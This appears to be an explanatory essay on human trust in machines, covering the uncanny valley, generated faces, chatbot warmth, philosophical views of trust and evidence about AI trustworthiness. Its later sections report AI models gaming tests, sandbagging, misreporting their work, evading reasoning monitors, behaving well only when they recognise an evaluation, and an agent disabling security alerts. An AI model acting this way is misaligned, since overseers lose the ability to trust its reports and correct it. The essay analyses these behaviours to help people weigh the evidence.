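The large eyes may have failed because they made the robot look wrong. In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots look almost human and seem eerie. He thought liking would recover only when a robot was nearly indistinguishable from a person, and he called the dip the uncanny valley. If people distrust what they find eerie, adding human features to a machine could make people trust it less.

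Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, reviewed 53 studies of this question. Forty-one of them tested whether the uncanny valley affects trust or something related, such as willingness to follow advice. Ten found no effect, 17 found a direct effect, and 24 found one that was indirect or depended on the circumstances. (Ten studies found both a direct effect and one of the more complicated kind.)

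The review's strongest example of a direct effect is a 2016 study by Maya Mathur and David Reichling. They showed people pictures of real robots' faces and asked how much of a virtual $100 they would entrust to each robot. The amounts followed much the same curve as people's liking for the robots, with a dip for those that looked almost human. The researchers repeated the result with digitally composed faces, which makes it less likely that some other peculiarity of the real robots caused the dip.

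In other studies, the dip in trust depended on the robot's job or the person's age. Jung and colleagues showed 505 people pictures of five robots and described each one as either a hotel receptionist or a tutor. Trust fell for the almost human robot in both jobs, but less for the tutor. In a study of 255 people by Tu and colleagues, young and middle-aged adults trusted almost human robots less, but people aged 60 to 87 trusted robots more the more human the robots looked.

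Some people find an artificial face eerie without trusting it less. In a 2022 study of 119 people, Kim found that hyper-realistic avatars seemed more uncanny than cartoonish ones but just as trustworthy. Eeriness can wear off. Maike Paetzel-Prüsmann and Ginevra Castellano gave a Furhat robot a blended face that made people uncomfortable at first. The 48 participants felt less uneasy after the robot introduced itself, and they also thought it more competent after playing a game with it.

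Counting studies can't show how strong the effect is. Alipour and colleagues accepted each study's reported findings and counted a brain-scanning study of 21 people the same as Jung's study of 505. In 42 of the 53 studies, people only looked at images, watched videos or read transcripts, and in 46 the researchers relied entirely on what people said about their trust or intentions. None of the studies measured trust through the decisions people made while interacting with the machine.

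The trust people report in a machine can differ from how they act. In research by Philipp Kulms and Stefan Kopp, participants tended to report more trust in a computer adviser when it looked more human, but whether they followed its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was. This suggests that a humanlike appearance may matter less when people can judge the quality of a machine's work.

### Computer-generated faces

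Some image programs have for years made faces that look like photographs. In 2022, Nightingale and Farid wrote in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* that these programs had "passed through the uncanny valley". They asked participants to tell real faces from faces made by a program called StyleGAN2, and to judge how trustworthy the faces looked. Participants could hardly tell the two kinds apart and rated the generated faces as more trustworthy, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*.

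StyleGAN2 consists of two neural networks. One generates faces, and the other tries to distinguish them from photographs of real people. As training continues, the first network gets better at producing faces that the second classifies as real. Neither network is trained to make faces look trustworthy. People judge generated faces to be real more often than they do photographs. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* reports a possible explanation from Miller and colleagues, who suggest that generated faces look more average and more familiar than real ones, and that people mistake this for a sign that they are real. Since people also tend to trust typical faces, the same averageness could explain why generated faces look trustworthy.

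Generated faces don't have an advantage on every measure of trust. *The effects of facial appearance on measures of generalized trust* tested a questionnaire that uses pictures of faces to measure how much someone trusts people in general. Scores were about the same for generated faces as for most other sets, and only a set of "low trust" faces produced clearly lower scores. But the questionnaire was meant to measure differences between respondents, not between kinds of face, so it may not be the best test of Nightingale and Farid's result.

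Newer programs can also generate realistic pictures of particular people. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that viewers could not reliably spot generated pictures even of faces they already knew (*AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*). Recognising the person in a picture is therefore no longer good evidence that the picture is a real photograph.

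A lender can learn even less about a borrower from a generated face on a fake profile than from a real one. Among real people, looks and conduct may be weakly correlated. A generated face belongs to nobody, so it has no such connection with the conduct of the person using it. A swindler can also generate a hundred faces and keep the one that looks most honest. If swindlers do this more often than honest people choose flattering photographs, an unusually trustworthy-looking profile picture is evidence that its owner is dishonest.

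Labels might help people avoid mistaking generated faces and voices for real ones. According to *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, a study of computer-generated mindfulness exercises, people are more likely to take generated voices for human when the voices aren't labeled as artificial. Earlier research found that such voices sounded as realistic as human ones but no more realistic, so the advantage of generated faces may not extend to voices. Labels may not change how trustworthy a face or voice seems, however. In Jaeger and colleagues' fictitious court cases, warnings about face-reading had no clear effect on verdicts.

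### Warm and competent chatbots

A chatbot without a face can still give an impression of character through its wording. Even when an artificial agent has a face, its manner may matter more. In a study that Alipour and colleagues describe, 441 people had a consultation with a virtual doctor whose appearance ranged from a cartoon to a real person. The 3D-animated versions seemed the eeriest. Bedside manner, including a friendly tone and signs of empathy, significantly affected whether people intended to follow the doctor's advice, but eeriness did not.

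Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied only a chatbot's manner. They gave Google's Gemini 2.0 model written instructions to show a minimal, medium or maximal amount of each trait. For 58 participants they varied warmth and competence, and for another 57 they varied cognitive empathy (working out what someone is feeling) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Each participant asked the chatbot about one topic (biology, American history, healthy living or relationships) and met all nine combinations of levels of the two traits. They rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges. The 115 participants had more than 2,000 exchanges in total.

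The table gives the difference in average ratings between the minimal and maximal versions of each trait.

| Trait | Change in trust | Change in how human the chatbot seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | no significant effect |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | no significant effect | +0.49 |

Competence affected trust almost four times as much as warmth did. When a chatbot appeared to share the user's feelings, it seemed more human but gained no trust. So making a machine more humanlike and making people trust it are partly separate tasks, at least in short conversations about everyday subjects.

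Warmth also affected how competent the chatbot seemed. The warmest version received a competence rating 0.40 points higher than the coldest, although both had the same instructions about competence. This resembles the halo effect, and a more competent chatbot likewise seemed warmer.

Most of these gains came from raising warmth from minimal to medium, and going from medium to maximal added almost nothing to trust. Oosterhof and Todorov found something similar with faces, where ratings levelled off at the trustworthy end. A designer who wants people to trust a chatbot may therefore gain more by making it less cold than by making it extremely friendly. Kadambi and colleagues' analysis doesn't support their further claim that friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human, because they found no significant interaction between warmth and competence in how human it seemed.

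All the participants knew they were talking to a machine, so the effects did not depend on deceiving them about that. Their average age was under 21, and they based their ratings on just two exchanges. Someone who has used a chatbot for months has also seen whether its advice works, and may care less about its tone.

It can be reasonable to trust a more competent chatbot more, since a competent adviser is more likely to be right. But the instructions changed both what the chatbot told people and how it said it, and the study did not measure whether its answers were correct. Participants may have trusted it more because its answers were better, or only because they sounded better. If a designer adds warm wording to every answer, right or wrong, that wording has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence that an answer is correct.

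An experiment on whether warmth misleads people has to record how often they accept wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot is equally accurate whether its tone is warm or cold, and users accept 90 per cent of its right answers in both cases. If they accept 40 per cent of its wrong answers when it is cold and 60 per cent when it is warm, warmth has made them less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Higher trust ratings alone wouldn't show this, because a user who trusts a chatbot more might still check its answers just as carefully.

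### Masotti's argument

The philosopher Masotti, in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, argues that emotional displays by machines lead people to trust them when they shouldn't. One of his examples is Alan, who tells a chatbot called FriendGPT about his mental health problems. It replies that it hurts to hear how hard things have been and promises to be there when he needs it, while its avatar gives a reassuring smile. Alan starts to trust it for emotional support. Masotti's argument runs roughly as follows:

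1. When people display compassion or guilt, this reliably indicates that they can be trusted in certain ways.
2. People respond to such displays from machines much as they do to displays from people.
3. Machines can produce the displays without having the emotions or the motives that go with them.
4. Most current machines are not trustworthy on any major view of trust.
5. So when emotional displays lead people to trust current machines, that trust is usually misplaced.

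Masotti calls trust appropriate if the trusted party is trustworthy and misplaced if it is not, regardless of the truster's reasons. He calls the lack of connection between a machine's displays and its trustworthiness the Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap.

Masotti begins his case for the first premise with a driver whose car has broken down on a deserted road. One stranger offers help with a warm smile and a concerned voice, and another makes the same offer with a blank face and a flat voice. Most people would trust the first stranger more. Masotti also imagines a friend who has gossiped about you and apologises without any sign of guilt, which makes you doubt her promise not to do it again. He cites research in which apologies led to more forgiveness when the wrongdoer seemed to feel guilty.

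These examples show that people treat compassion and guilt as evidence of trustworthiness, but not that they are right to. They are right only if compassionate-looking strangers are more helpful than blank-faced ones and guilty-looking friends are less likely to gossip again. Masotti replies that emotional manipulators are rare, since otherwise nobody would trust people on the basis of perceived emotion. But if most strangers who stop for a broken-down car are honest, trusting the ones who smile will usually turn out well even if smiling is unrelated to honesty. The study of emotional expressiveness gives Masotti some support, because cooperators showed more emotion than non-cooperators. The argument about machines doesn't depend on displays of emotion being strong evidence in people, because if they are poor evidence even there, trusting a machine because of them is no better justified.

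There is more direct evidence that people respond to machines in a similar way. Nexi's gestures affected trust, and so did the chatbot's warmth in Kadambi and colleagues' study. Masotti adds that people are overly polite when they give a computer feedback on its performance, even when they say that computers have no feelings. In a 2023 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, 67 per cent of participants thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious. But a user can be polite to a machine out of habit without relying on it for anything important. Of the qualities Kadambi and colleagues tested, affective empathy comes closest to FriendGPT's claim to feel hurt, and it had no significant effect on trust.

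Masotti assumes that machines have no emotions of the relevant kind, partly because many researchers think emotions involve a body that has to keep itself alive. Someone who rejects this assumption could still accept that a chatbot's wording is poor evidence of what it will do later. A program can produce "I will be here when you need me" because such phrases are common in its training data or because its designers wanted a caring tone. In either case, the sentence gives Alan no reason to expect support next year.

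### Are current systems untrustworthy on every view?

Much of the argument depends on the claim that most current systems are untrustworthy. Masotti tests this claim against three groups of views and finds it true on all of them, though some support it better than others.

On motivational views, a trustworthy party does the right thing for the right reasons. Masotti follows the philosophers Dorsch and Deroy, who hold that current AI systems can't act for moral reasons. If they are right, all trust in these systems is misplaced, including trust in a chatbot that never expresses emotion. Emotional displays could make misplaced trust more common, but they wouldn't be the reason it is misplaced.

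On bidirectional views of trust, the trusted party must recognise that someone is relying on it and treat this as a reason to do what it is relied on to do. Masotti compares AI systems to calculators, which produce the same answer whether or not anyone depends on it. The comparison is less convincing for a chatbot, whose answer may change if a user says that he is about to act on it. A defender of Masotti could reply that the chatbot is responding to words about reliance, not treating reliance as a reason. This may be correct, but the reply needs an account of what treating something as a reason involves, which the calculator comparison doesn't provide.

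Value-alignment views of trust require the trusted party to be reliable because it shares the truster's relevant values. Masotti argues that current AI systems don't meet this standard, citing the general difficulty of aligning AI with human values and the business model of companion apps such as Replika, which he says exist to maximise subscriptions. He accepts that future systems could meet it. But a company's motives don't determine how its product behaves. Trust is also relative to a task, so a system with the wrong values overall might still have the right ones for, say, checking a translation.

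Masotti also leaves out some views that are more favorable to machines. On risk-assessment views, motives don't matter, so a system with a good record could count as trustworthy for a particular task. Masotti would call this mere reliance. He mentions Hardin's account but doesn't test it. A chatbot has no obvious interest in its relationship with Alan, but the company that sells it does, because it wants him to keep paying. On Hardin's account, Alan may therefore have some reason to trust the company while he remains a profitable customer. But the company's interest in keeping him as a customer could also lead it to encourage him to depend on the chatbot more than is good for him.

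The premise is therefore too strong if "every major view" includes all the main accounts of trust. Masotti partly allows for this by limiting his claim to most current systems and treating any trustworthy one as an exception. But whether exceptions are rare depends on which systems people use and what they trust them to do, and he doesn't survey either.

A weaker version of his argument avoids the problem. Masotti points out that even if FriendGPT will support Alan for years, its compassionate words are no evidence that it will. Alan would be like the lender who trusts an honest stranger because he likes her face. His trust turns out well, but he had no good grounds for it. This conclusion holds whichever account of trust is correct, as long as the system's display of compassion is unconnected with what it will do.

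Whether a chatbot's warmth is evidence that it can be trusted is an empirical question. Companies that take care over a chatbot's tone might also take more care over its accuracy, in which case warmth would be weak evidence in its favour. But the companies most interested in keeping people talking might add the most warmth, which would make it evidence against the chatbot. Users can't tell which is true just by comparing the wording of several products.

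### Reminders and promises

One possible remedy is to keep reminding users that a chatbot has no feelings and that its apparent feelings are no reason to trust it. Masotti calls these reminders authenticity alerts and doubts that they would work well. He cites Sherry Turkle's account of thirty children who met a robot called Cog at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Cog's main developer spent about half an hour showing each child how it worked, including the instructions scrolling on a screen. Within minutes, the children were again treating Cog as a playmate and competing for its attention.

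Adults may be better at keeping the lesson in mind, and wanting to play with a robot isn't the same as trusting it. But a reminder can't help Alan the way it helped Dunn and Schweitzer's students, who could attribute their anger to a film, because his warm feeling comes from the chatbot itself.

Another remedy is to make the displays informative. Developers could build a chatbot that expresses concern only when it will go on to provide the support that concern suggests. Users could then rely on its expressions even if it felt nothing, because the displays would again have a likelihood ratio above 1. Masotti sees two main obstacles. The same display means different things in different cultures, so enthusiasm that reassures an American user might not reassure a Japanese one. The chatbot's future behavior also isn't guaranteed, because its owner can change it or shut it down. Replika's owner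 once removed some of the chatbot's features, and users reported great distress.

FriendGPT therefore can't guarantee the support it promises Alan, however well its expressions match its behaviour today. The company that owns it could offer a guarantee instead, for example by agreeing to keep the service unchanged for five years. Alan would then have to judge whether the company keeps its agreements, and he could look for evidence in its record.

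## What counts as evidence that a machine can be trusted

Alan can judge the company behind FriendGPT much as he would judge a borrower. Judging the chatbot itself is harder, and some philosophers think it makes no sense to ask whether he can trust it.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that her old car was reliable rather than trustworthy, because people can trust only things that have wills. She allowed for trust in artificial agents, but her examples were firms and government bodies. On her account, evidence that people can trust a machine would have to show that it is an agent and has goodwill, and even a million correct answers would not show either.

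Al (2023) argues in *(E)-Trust and Its Function* that trust serves to help people cope with being vulnerable to one another, which it can do only if the trusted party responds to being trusted. He thinks institutions and animals may be able to respond this way but narrow AI systems can't, so people should instead trust those they can hold responsible. To change his mind, someone would have to show that a system takes more care because a person depends on it. A researcher could test this by giving a system the same task with and without a person depending on the result, though a chatbot that took more care might be reacting only to the wording.

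Al's argument in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* is easiest to accept for the everyday systems it uses as examples, such as Netflix recommendations and Google Maps. The argument is less clearly right about an AI agent that can hold a conversation and carry out a week's work.

Safdari (2024), in *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations*, argues that people can trust robots and AI systems, and that this trust begins with empathy. Someone who empathises with a machine treats it as a kind of other mind, which Safdari calls an "otheroid", and a long history of dealing with it turns the empathy into trust. That history could be good evidence that the machine can be trusted, even for a philosopher who cares only about risk, but the empathy is not evidence, since a designer can produce it by giving the machine a caring tone. Safdari therefore gives a better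 explanation of how people come to trust machines than of when they should.

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe a study in which participants thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This doesn't refute Jones or Al, because people can trust something that cannot be trustworthy. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) describes this happening with social robots and recommends not trusting them for now, partly because it may be unclear who is responsible when they do harm.

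None of these philosophers denies that people rely on machines. A woman who lets an AI agent manage her email needs to know whether it will do what she counts on, whatever she calls her attitude to it. She can ask about its competence, as she would with a person. She can also ask about its disposition rather than its willingness, since a machine can have a disposition without having a will. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines disposition as a model's stable tendencies to behave in particular ways, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction.

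### Competence and disposition

Passing a driving test is good evidence of competence, because hardly anyone who can't park will manage it in front of an examiner. It is poor evidence that a driver won't read her messages at the wheel, because nearly everyone can leave a phone alone for forty minutes. The reverse is true of failures, since a learner who parks badly may just be nervous, while one who answers her phone during the test reveals a lot about how she drives alone.

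An AI system generally needs ability to solve a hard new problem, but it can behave well on a particular occasion despite having bad tendencies. Everett and colleagues draw a similar distinction between performance trust, which concerns whether a system does its job, and moral trust, which concerns whether it seems ethical and sincere. They point out that a system can be highly capable but deceptive.

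Cheating makes the two harder to separate. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. On METR's software tasks, the model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

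| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting every attempt as a failure probably understates the model's ability, because a model that copies an answer might have been able to work it out. But most jobs have no hidden answer to copy, so counting the attempts as successes overstates its ability. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but those scores came from OpenAI.

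Anthropic's 2026 risk report warns that models might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Researchers call this sandbagging, and one possible motive is to make the model's own release more likely. A low score on such a test is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one.

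### Performance records

Records of real work are often better evidence than tests. An AI system can build up a much longer record than any person can, because thousands of copies of the same model may work at once, and what one copy does is evidence about the others.

Even a system with a long faultless record can have rare failures. If it completes n independent tasks without a serious fault, then by a standard rule the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval for its fault rate is about 3/n. After 300 such tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. The tasks also have to resemble the ones that matter, since an agent that has only sorted email has had little opportunity to misuse a bank account.

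A machine's record can also go out of date without anyone noticing, because companies update models without changing their names and businesses retrain them for specialised work. People change too, but a lender would notice if someone else used a borrower's name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, though the model's name had stayed the same.

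### When a system can recognise the test

Developers don't want to wait for a record to build up, so they put models in situations designed to tempt them. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its new system is trustworthy. Trustworthy systems pass its test 99 per cent of the time and untrustworthy ones 20 per cent of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is trustworthy is:

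0.99 / (0.99 + 0.20) = 83 per cent

Now suppose that untrustworthy systems often recognise the test and behave well until it is over, so that 95 per cent of them pass. A pass then raises the chance that the system is trustworthy only to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95), or 51 per cent. The company learns almost nothing from the pass, although the system's performance is the same in both cases.

The change is gradual. In the next table, untrustworthy systems pass 99 per cent of the tests they recognise and 20 per cent of those they do not.

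| Tests that untrustworthy systems recognise | Their overall pass rate | Chance of being trustworthy after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 per cent | 83 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 40 per cent | 71 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 60 per cent | 62 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 79 per cent | 56 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 95 per cent | 51 per cent | 17 per cent |

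If systems can recognise a test, a company can still use it to reject bad systems but not to certify good ones, because failures remain informative long after passes have stopped being so.

Repeating the test helps only if an untrustworthy system might recognise it on one occasion and miss it on another. When untrustworthy systems pass 20 per cent of the time, a second independent pass raises the chance that the system is trustworthy from 83 to 96 per cent. But if the same untrustworthy systems recognise every version of the test, a thousand passes provide no more evidence than one.

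### How often models recognise tests

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, reported that evaluation awareness was rising, and newer results suggest the same.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave twelve models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within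 months.

These scores measure how well models can spot a test when asked. A model that can do this may never consider the possibility while working on a task. Li and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, assuming the models answered honestly.

Models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions gives only a lower limit on how often they recognise one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for recognition inside six smaller models using a probe, a simple formula that sorts prompts by the pattern of activity they produce in the network. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated tests from ordinary conversations with a score above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses showed no sign of recognising a test, and models were hardly more likely to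 mention one when given the prompts the probe classed as most test-like. If the probe is right, models usually don't mention the tests they recognise.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A system's recognition that it is being tested weakens the test only if it changes what the system does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore separates recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. It also cites experiments in which researchers changed how often a model complied with harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being tested. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers caused the change. But Kaplan cites research in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

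Small changes in the prompt can now greatly change how a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made hardly any difference (57 per cent against 53).

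These figures show how much an announcement can weaken the evidence from clean runs. Suppose a trustworthy model avoids the shortcut 99 per cent of the time, and the tester thinks a new model is equally likely to be trustworthy or to behave like Fable 5.2. Ten clean runs raise the chance that it is trustworthy to 98 per cent without the announcement, but only to 65 per cent with it. The experiment took a couple of days and the comparison used a single artificial task, so peralice calls the results very tentative.

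A sincere manner is no substitute for checking what a model did, and the same is true of people. Fable 5.2 at first seemed almost unbelievably honest. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's accounts of its work were so convincing that the grader appeared to be faulty. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed what its solutions did.

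Models can also behave worse in a test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how often six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in roughly comparable cases from real programming work. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases and 5 to 24 per cent of real ones.

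Whether models respected a warning seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed they were being tested. When they guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, they respected the warning 61.3 per cent of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, they did so 22.8 per cent of the time, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. A well-meaning system can therefore fail by misreading the test. If trustworthy systems fail half the time for this reason and untrustworthy ones fail 80 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the probability that a system is trustworthy only from 50 to 38 per cent.

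OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in real use. Such a test can help a company choose between two models, even if it can't predict how often either will misbehave.

### Looking inside

If behaviour in a test is weak evidence, researchers can try to examine the system directly. Kaplan deliberately gave two small models bad tendencies by retraining them on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. He then asked them about other matters, such as whether they would accept being shut down, and used published code to measure changes in their internal activity.

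One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, it answered like a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful. But its internal readings shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew, revealing a change that the standard test did not detect. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the model's answers shifted in the same way.

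The model's written reasoning was about as well behaved as its answers, so it was not hiding bad intentions behind good answers. Even replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to conceal some of the change. In this case, the model's behavior under one setting was poor evidence of its behavior under another. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so Kaplan recommends testing models both with and without it.

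A probe of a model's internal workings is only as reliable as the examples researchers used to build it, and in some layers Heidari and colleagues' probes did worse than guessing. Nobody can yet tell whether a model is trustworthy just by examining its internals. Probing also requires access that companies with closed models seldom give to outsiders. Asking the model about itself is no alternative because, as Kaplan points out, its self-description comes from the same parameters that may have changed.

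### Incidents and outside checks

An incident report shows what a system has done, and no number of passed tests changes that. According to Infobae, a user told one of OpenAI's agents not to send messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it thought the instruction covered them. The agent may have had no bad tendency. It misjudged the limits of its task, like Baier's babysitter who painted the nursery purple.

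A lack of incidents is harder to interpret, because it may only mean that nobody was looking. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly. OpenAI had monitored the model's use inside the company, found problems and told METR about them, which suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse ones. METR warned that it could be more worrying if future models appeared to behave much better, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

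Outsiders have less to gain than companies do from missing a machine's faults, but a favourable report is good evidence only if an unfavourable one would also have been published. METR published its post on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

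OpenAI has since given outsiders more access. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company. Their work includes examining whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice if a model tried. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals limit its conclusions.

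Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

### Reading a system card

Developers publish most of their evidence in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model. These contain both kinds of evidence, but outsiders can usually check the claims about competence more easily. Anyone with access to a model can give it a new programming problem, but few people can search thousands of internal records for signs of deception.

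In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* described the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as "low" and similar to that of an earlier model. The finding came from Anthropic's own automated assessment. How reassuring it is depends on how often Mythos 5 recognised that it was being assessed and how it behaved when it did.

According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits and found signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. But cheema complains that Anthropic's card for the model gives little or no indication of whether awareness made its behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without this, a reader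 can't judge how strongly a good audit result supports trusting the model. Awareness would weaken that support only a little if it mostly changed the tone of answers, but a lot if it turned sabotage into obedience.

thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes several unflattering results from OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model, Sol. Both models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more awareness of being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Companies have little reason to invent unflattering findings, so these are more credible than the favourable ones. thezvi argues that a similar score from a more test-aware model is bad news, because it is weaker evidence of good behaviour.

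Outside evaluators sometimes decide they can't reach a verdict. Heidari and colleagues describe one who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model frequently mentioned that it was being tested, which would have made the results unreliable. Anthropic itself published the refusal. Such a refusal is a reason to give less weight to the tests the model passed, though it isn't evidence that the model is dangerous.

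### What an ordinary user can rely on

Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a trip or check a contract can't run any of these tests, but she can check its answers. *Caveat usor* (2023) recommends epistemic vigilance, a readiness to stop taking a system's output for granted when signs of malfunction appear. This works for garbled text or contradictory figures, but not for a fluent answer that is wrong, so the user also needs to check some answers that look fine.

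How many answers she should check depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and always finds any mistake, while a missed mistake loses her five hours. Skipping the check saves time on average only if fewer than one answer in thirty is wrong. By the rule for faultless records, she would need to check about ninety similar answers and find no mistakes to be reasonably confident that the error rate is that low. She may reach ninety quickly for a job such as converting recipe quantities, but she probably never will for legal advice. An update to the machine could also mean she has to start again.

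This record is evidence of competence at one kind of task, but it is very little evidence of what an agent would do with her passwords. She can reduce that risk by restricting what the agent is able to do, for example by letting it draft payments but not send them. Like security for a loan, these restrictions limit the damage without making the agent more trustworthy.

She should also check that any published evidence is about the product she uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model with different safeguards, and only Fable is available for general use. A test of Mythos may not show how Fable would behave when she uses it. Test results may also not apply if she uses a setting that makes the model answer faster by reasoning less.

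She can also find out whether the company has reported its own incidents, announced changes before making them and compensated customers when something went wrong. A company can respond to being relied on and can be held responsible, so Al would allow her to trust it. Its past conduct is ordinary evidence of whether she should.
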